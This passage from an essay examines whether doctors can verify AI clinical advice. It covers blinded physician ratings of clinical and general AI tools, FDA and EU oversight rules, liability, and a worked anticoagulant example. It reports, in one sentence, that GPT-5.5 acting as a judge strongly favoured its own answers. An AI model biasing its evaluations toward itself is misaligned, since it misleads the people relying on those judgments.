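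The rule doesn't account for the chance that a check will lead a doctor to reject good advice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and a hurried second reader catches 30 of them but talks the doctor out of 5% of the 950 good ones. The doctor avoids 30 mistakes and makes about 48 new ones. She would have done better without the check unless the mistakes she avoided were serious enough to outweigh the larger number she made.

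Even when a decision carries a high risk of harm, a check that has almost no chance of finding the error is a waste of time. Reading the 2023 guideline a third time won't help the family doctor decide whether to restart the apixaban. She would do better to look for the scan report.

#### Why checking can take as long as deciding

Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that a doctor can quickly confirm what a source contains. Judging whether the AI's conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient can mean reading the studies, weighing those that disagree and reaching a conclusion independently. Ashoo asks why a doctor who wanted to avoid that work would then use an AI at all.

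Many questions don't need all that reading, because a label or a blood test settles them. When the reading is needed, the AI may still improve the decision even if it saves no time. A family doctor working alone might spend half an hour on the restart question and never come across ENRICH-AF, the trial in which an anticoagulant caused extra bleeding without clearly reducing strokes overall. If the AI mentions the trial and she spends the same half hour reading it, she will be better informed. But a clinic that buys an AI tool to shorten appointments is relying on its doctors not to do that reading.

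### What blinded ratings can show

A doctor who can't check every answer could choose a tool with a good record. The obvious evidence is research in which physicians rate answers without knowing which system wrote them. The best-known example, an NYU Langone Health study published in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026, compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general LLMs.

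The first version of *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* used only public test questions, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Peer reviewers objected that OpenAI had also developed one of the two tests and one of the leading models, and that the general models might have seen the questions in training. In response, Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) replaced the single judge with a panel of three LLMs and added a test with human judges.

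The new test used 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's own secure version of GPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer. They also rated Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
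| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general LLMs above the two clinical tools, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual raters. OpenEvidence scored lower partly because of its clarity rating, which averaged 2.84. No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others, but this is weak reassurance. A system that makes a serious error in 3% of answers would make only about three in 100 questions, too few to compare systems reliably.

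#### The objections

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's two main complaints. OpenEvidence says the public test questions had probably been in the general models' training data. It also alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a rival in-house product and the study appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, stands by the results and says the authors disclosed their interests as the rules required.

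The complaint about training data is fair for the public tests but not for the hospital's 100 questions. A conflict of interest could have influenced which questions the researchers used, but hardly the physicians' ratings, because the physicians didn't know which system they were rating.

UpToDate's complaint is harder to answer. It called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers published only some of the questions. It also noted that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. The study relied on physicians' judgment, so an error that sounded right to them would have scored well. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that an overall rating favours general models because they write more fluently. But she and Adam Rodman, another outside expert, found the physicians' ratings the most compelling part of the study.

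The researchers also submitted the questions in different ways, typing them into the clinical tools' websites but sending them to the general models through a programming interface. A website may shorten answers or add hidden instructions, which could account for some of the gap.

#### A second study with the opposite result

Feng and colleagues' study came out later the same month and favoured OpenEvidence. In it, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, each between two answers drawn at random from four systems: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT and Claude models were newer than those in the NYU study. The physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in about 41% of its comparisons, the other model more accurate in about 17%, and the two equal in the rest.

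OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. But they didn't know which system had written each answer, and OpenEvidence also did best on accuracy among physicians without an account. It also did best on a set of OpenAI's test questions, though by a smaller margin.

Such a rating is in large part an impression. Physicians took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which is enough to read two answers but not to look up their sources. In the main analysis, they rated the quality of the sources without seeing citations, presumably judging by guidelines named in the text. All four systems also did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long, but GPT-5.5 may have done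 worse because its answers were usually shorter.

The study also casts doubt on the NYU team's other fix, the panel of LLM judges. When Feng and colleagues had LLMs make the same comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The combined rankings of three LLM judges were roughly uncorrelated with the physicians', although the judges generally agreed on the best system.

Both teams may be right. One took its questions from a hospital's GPT and the other from OpenEvidence, and doctors may ask each tool the kind of question it handles well. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a November comparison of ten systems, also found that rankings depend on the test. OpenEvidence led on real-world scenarios, while Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, led on standardised ones. A general model came second on the standardised scenarios but seventh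 on the real-world ones.

Blinded ratings can therefore show which answers physicians prefer on a given set of questions when they don't know the brand, but not whether those answers would help patients, or whether they are correct when the physicians share a misconception. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improves outcomes. Rodman regards the clinical tools as reference works, which nobody expects to affect outcomes directly. That view is reasonable when a clinician looks up a dose, but less so when a tool recommends a treatment.

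### What the law assumes about checking

US law partly depends on whether a doctor could check the software's reasoning. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it interprets the four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal such as an electrocardiogram.
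- It works from medical information such as test results, guidelines and published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It enables her to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device, and the agency can regulate it. The first condition makes sense because software can detect patterns in images that people can't see. If a doctor can't check the software's reading of an image, someone has to test the software before she uses it.

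Two of the FDA's examples show what the fourth condition requires. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies the ones that best match her patient. A similar program for depression fails because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the best-matching studies. A program that links to papers must therefore also help the doctor judge whether they apply to her patient.

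The agency also excludes software for urgent decisions from this exemption, because doctors who lack time to review the software's reasoning are more prone to automation bias. Sepsis alarms are therefore still regulated as devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January 2026 revision moved this exclusion from the third condition to the fourth but still doesn't define "time critical".

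The agency also says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But the doctor often needs to check whether it is the only appropriate option.

The fourth condition is the weak point because it concerns what the maker intends the software to allow, not what doctors do with it. The examples that meet it assume a professional with "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient and a question about brain haemorrhage may have neither the time nor the training.

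#### Europe

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its recommendations.

The duty isn't yet in force. Under a 2026 European Union amendment, it starts on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, the duty starts on December 2, 2027.

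It may never apply to medical devices in this form. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to adopt specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's health committee has already adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, and the Council of the EU reports that Parliament aims to vote on its own in early 2027.

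Even if the duty takes effect, making doctors aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on the companies that make AI systems doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. That context includes the workload a hospital sets, such as 40 patients for one doctor in an afternoon.

#### Medical boards

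State medical boards license US physicians and can discipline them. In April 2024 their national federation published a policy that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm, as Ashoo reports. The federation accepts that she may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still requires her to interpret the output and justify her decision.

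### Who should answer for an undetected error

There is a good case for keeping the clinician responsible. She has examined the patient and can learn things that nobody typed into the AI system. She is also the last person who can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to look up the dose. Physicians already answer for decisions they base on laboratory tests and guidelines, although few can explain how the laboratory machines work.

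But the comparison with laboratory tests also weakens the argument. A doctor can rely on a potassium result because other people have tested the machine, and nobody expects her to repeat the measurement. The policy can leave her responsible for AI errors she had no realistic way to find.

Clinicians miss many errors even in studies designed to measure their checking. Ashoo describes a September 2026 experiment in which junior clinicians looked for invented statements in medical information from GPT-4o, an older model. They found 15.8% of the invented statements, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Experienced doctors might do better, but more reliable software could make the problem worse. AHRQ warns that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

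The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party can find out. A doctor should answer for a wrong dose that she could have checked on the label, for ignoring a fact in the record, and for not referring a patient whose problem was beyond her. She shouldn't carry the blame alone for an error that no reasonable check would have revealed, because the company that built the system and the hospital that installed it can test it on thousands of cases and she can't. The boards' statement, as Ashoo quotes it, doesn't make this distinction.

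### What to do when checking fails

A hospital can restrict an AI system to the kinds of question on which someone has tested the current version. Rodman does this informally, using OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. A formal limit needs more evidence than the published comparisons provide. Feng and colleagues used 620 questions across 30 specialties, about 21 each, and caution that this is too few to judge performance in any one specialty.

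Audits can catch errors that individual doctors don't notice. If 3% of the decisions in which doctors followed AI advice contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one for specialists to find. The hospital can then look for a pattern, such as missed dose reductions in patients with weak kidneys. An audit comes too late for the patients in the sample, and it can't find errors when the specialists don't know the right answer either.

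Referral works when the evidence exists but the doctor lacks the skill to apply it. It causes a delay, which she can sometimes estimate. Referral is less useful when the specialists are also guessing, although a specialist who admits this is more helpful than a chatbot's confident answer.

If a treatment is safe to stop and works quickly, the doctor can try it. She and the patient should agree beforehand what they will measure and when they will stop. Four weeks on a new blood pressure tablet, with readings at home, will usually show whether it lowers the pressure.

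Finally, the doctor can decline the advice and do what she would have done without it. This is sensible when she can neither check nor explain the advice, particularly if following it is riskier than usual care. But declining isn't automatically safe, because the AI may have been right and the patient may go without a treatment they needed.

### Restarting the anticoagulant

Most of these fallbacks help little with suggestion (a), to restart apixaban in the 78-year-old woman. Few hospitals will have tested or audited an AI system on enough patients with both atrial fibrillation and an earlier brain haemorrhage. A trial of treatment is no use either, because even a year without a haemorrhage would be very weak evidence that restarting was safe.

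The remaining option is referral, with the advice on hold in the meantime. On the earlier invented figures, a four-week wait would do her little net harm and might benefit her. In patients like her, the drug prevented four ischaemic strokes a year per 100 patients, so four weeks without it would mean about three more strokes per 1,000 patients. But it also caused two to six extra haemorrhages a year per 100 patients, so the wait would avoid roughly two to five haemorrhages per 1,000.

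If last year's bleed was in the outer part of the brain, the doctor has good reason to decline the AI's suggestion unless the specialist disagrees. If it was deep, she also needs the specialist's estimate of the patient's yearly risk of another bleed without the drug, and she needs to know how much worse the patient considers a bleed than an ischaemic stroke, which only the patient can decide.

The drug triples that yearly risk. If the risk without the drug is r per cent, the drug adds 2r haemorrhages per 100 patients while preventing four ischaemic strokes. If she considers a haemorrhage w times as bad as an ischaemic stroke, the harm and benefit balance when w × 2r = 4, or r = 2 ÷ w.

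| How she regards a haemorrhage | Restarting is better if her yearly risk of one is below |
|---|---|
| As bad as an ischaemic stroke | 2% |
| Twice as bad | 1% |
| Four times as bad | 0.5% |

Suppose the specialist puts her risk somewhere between 1% and 3%. If she considers the two kinds of stroke equally bad, her limit is 2%, which falls inside that range, so either choice is defensible. No further check available today would show that one is a mistake. If she considers a haemorrhage twice as bad, her limit is 1% and nearly the whole range is above it, so she would do better to stay off the drug.
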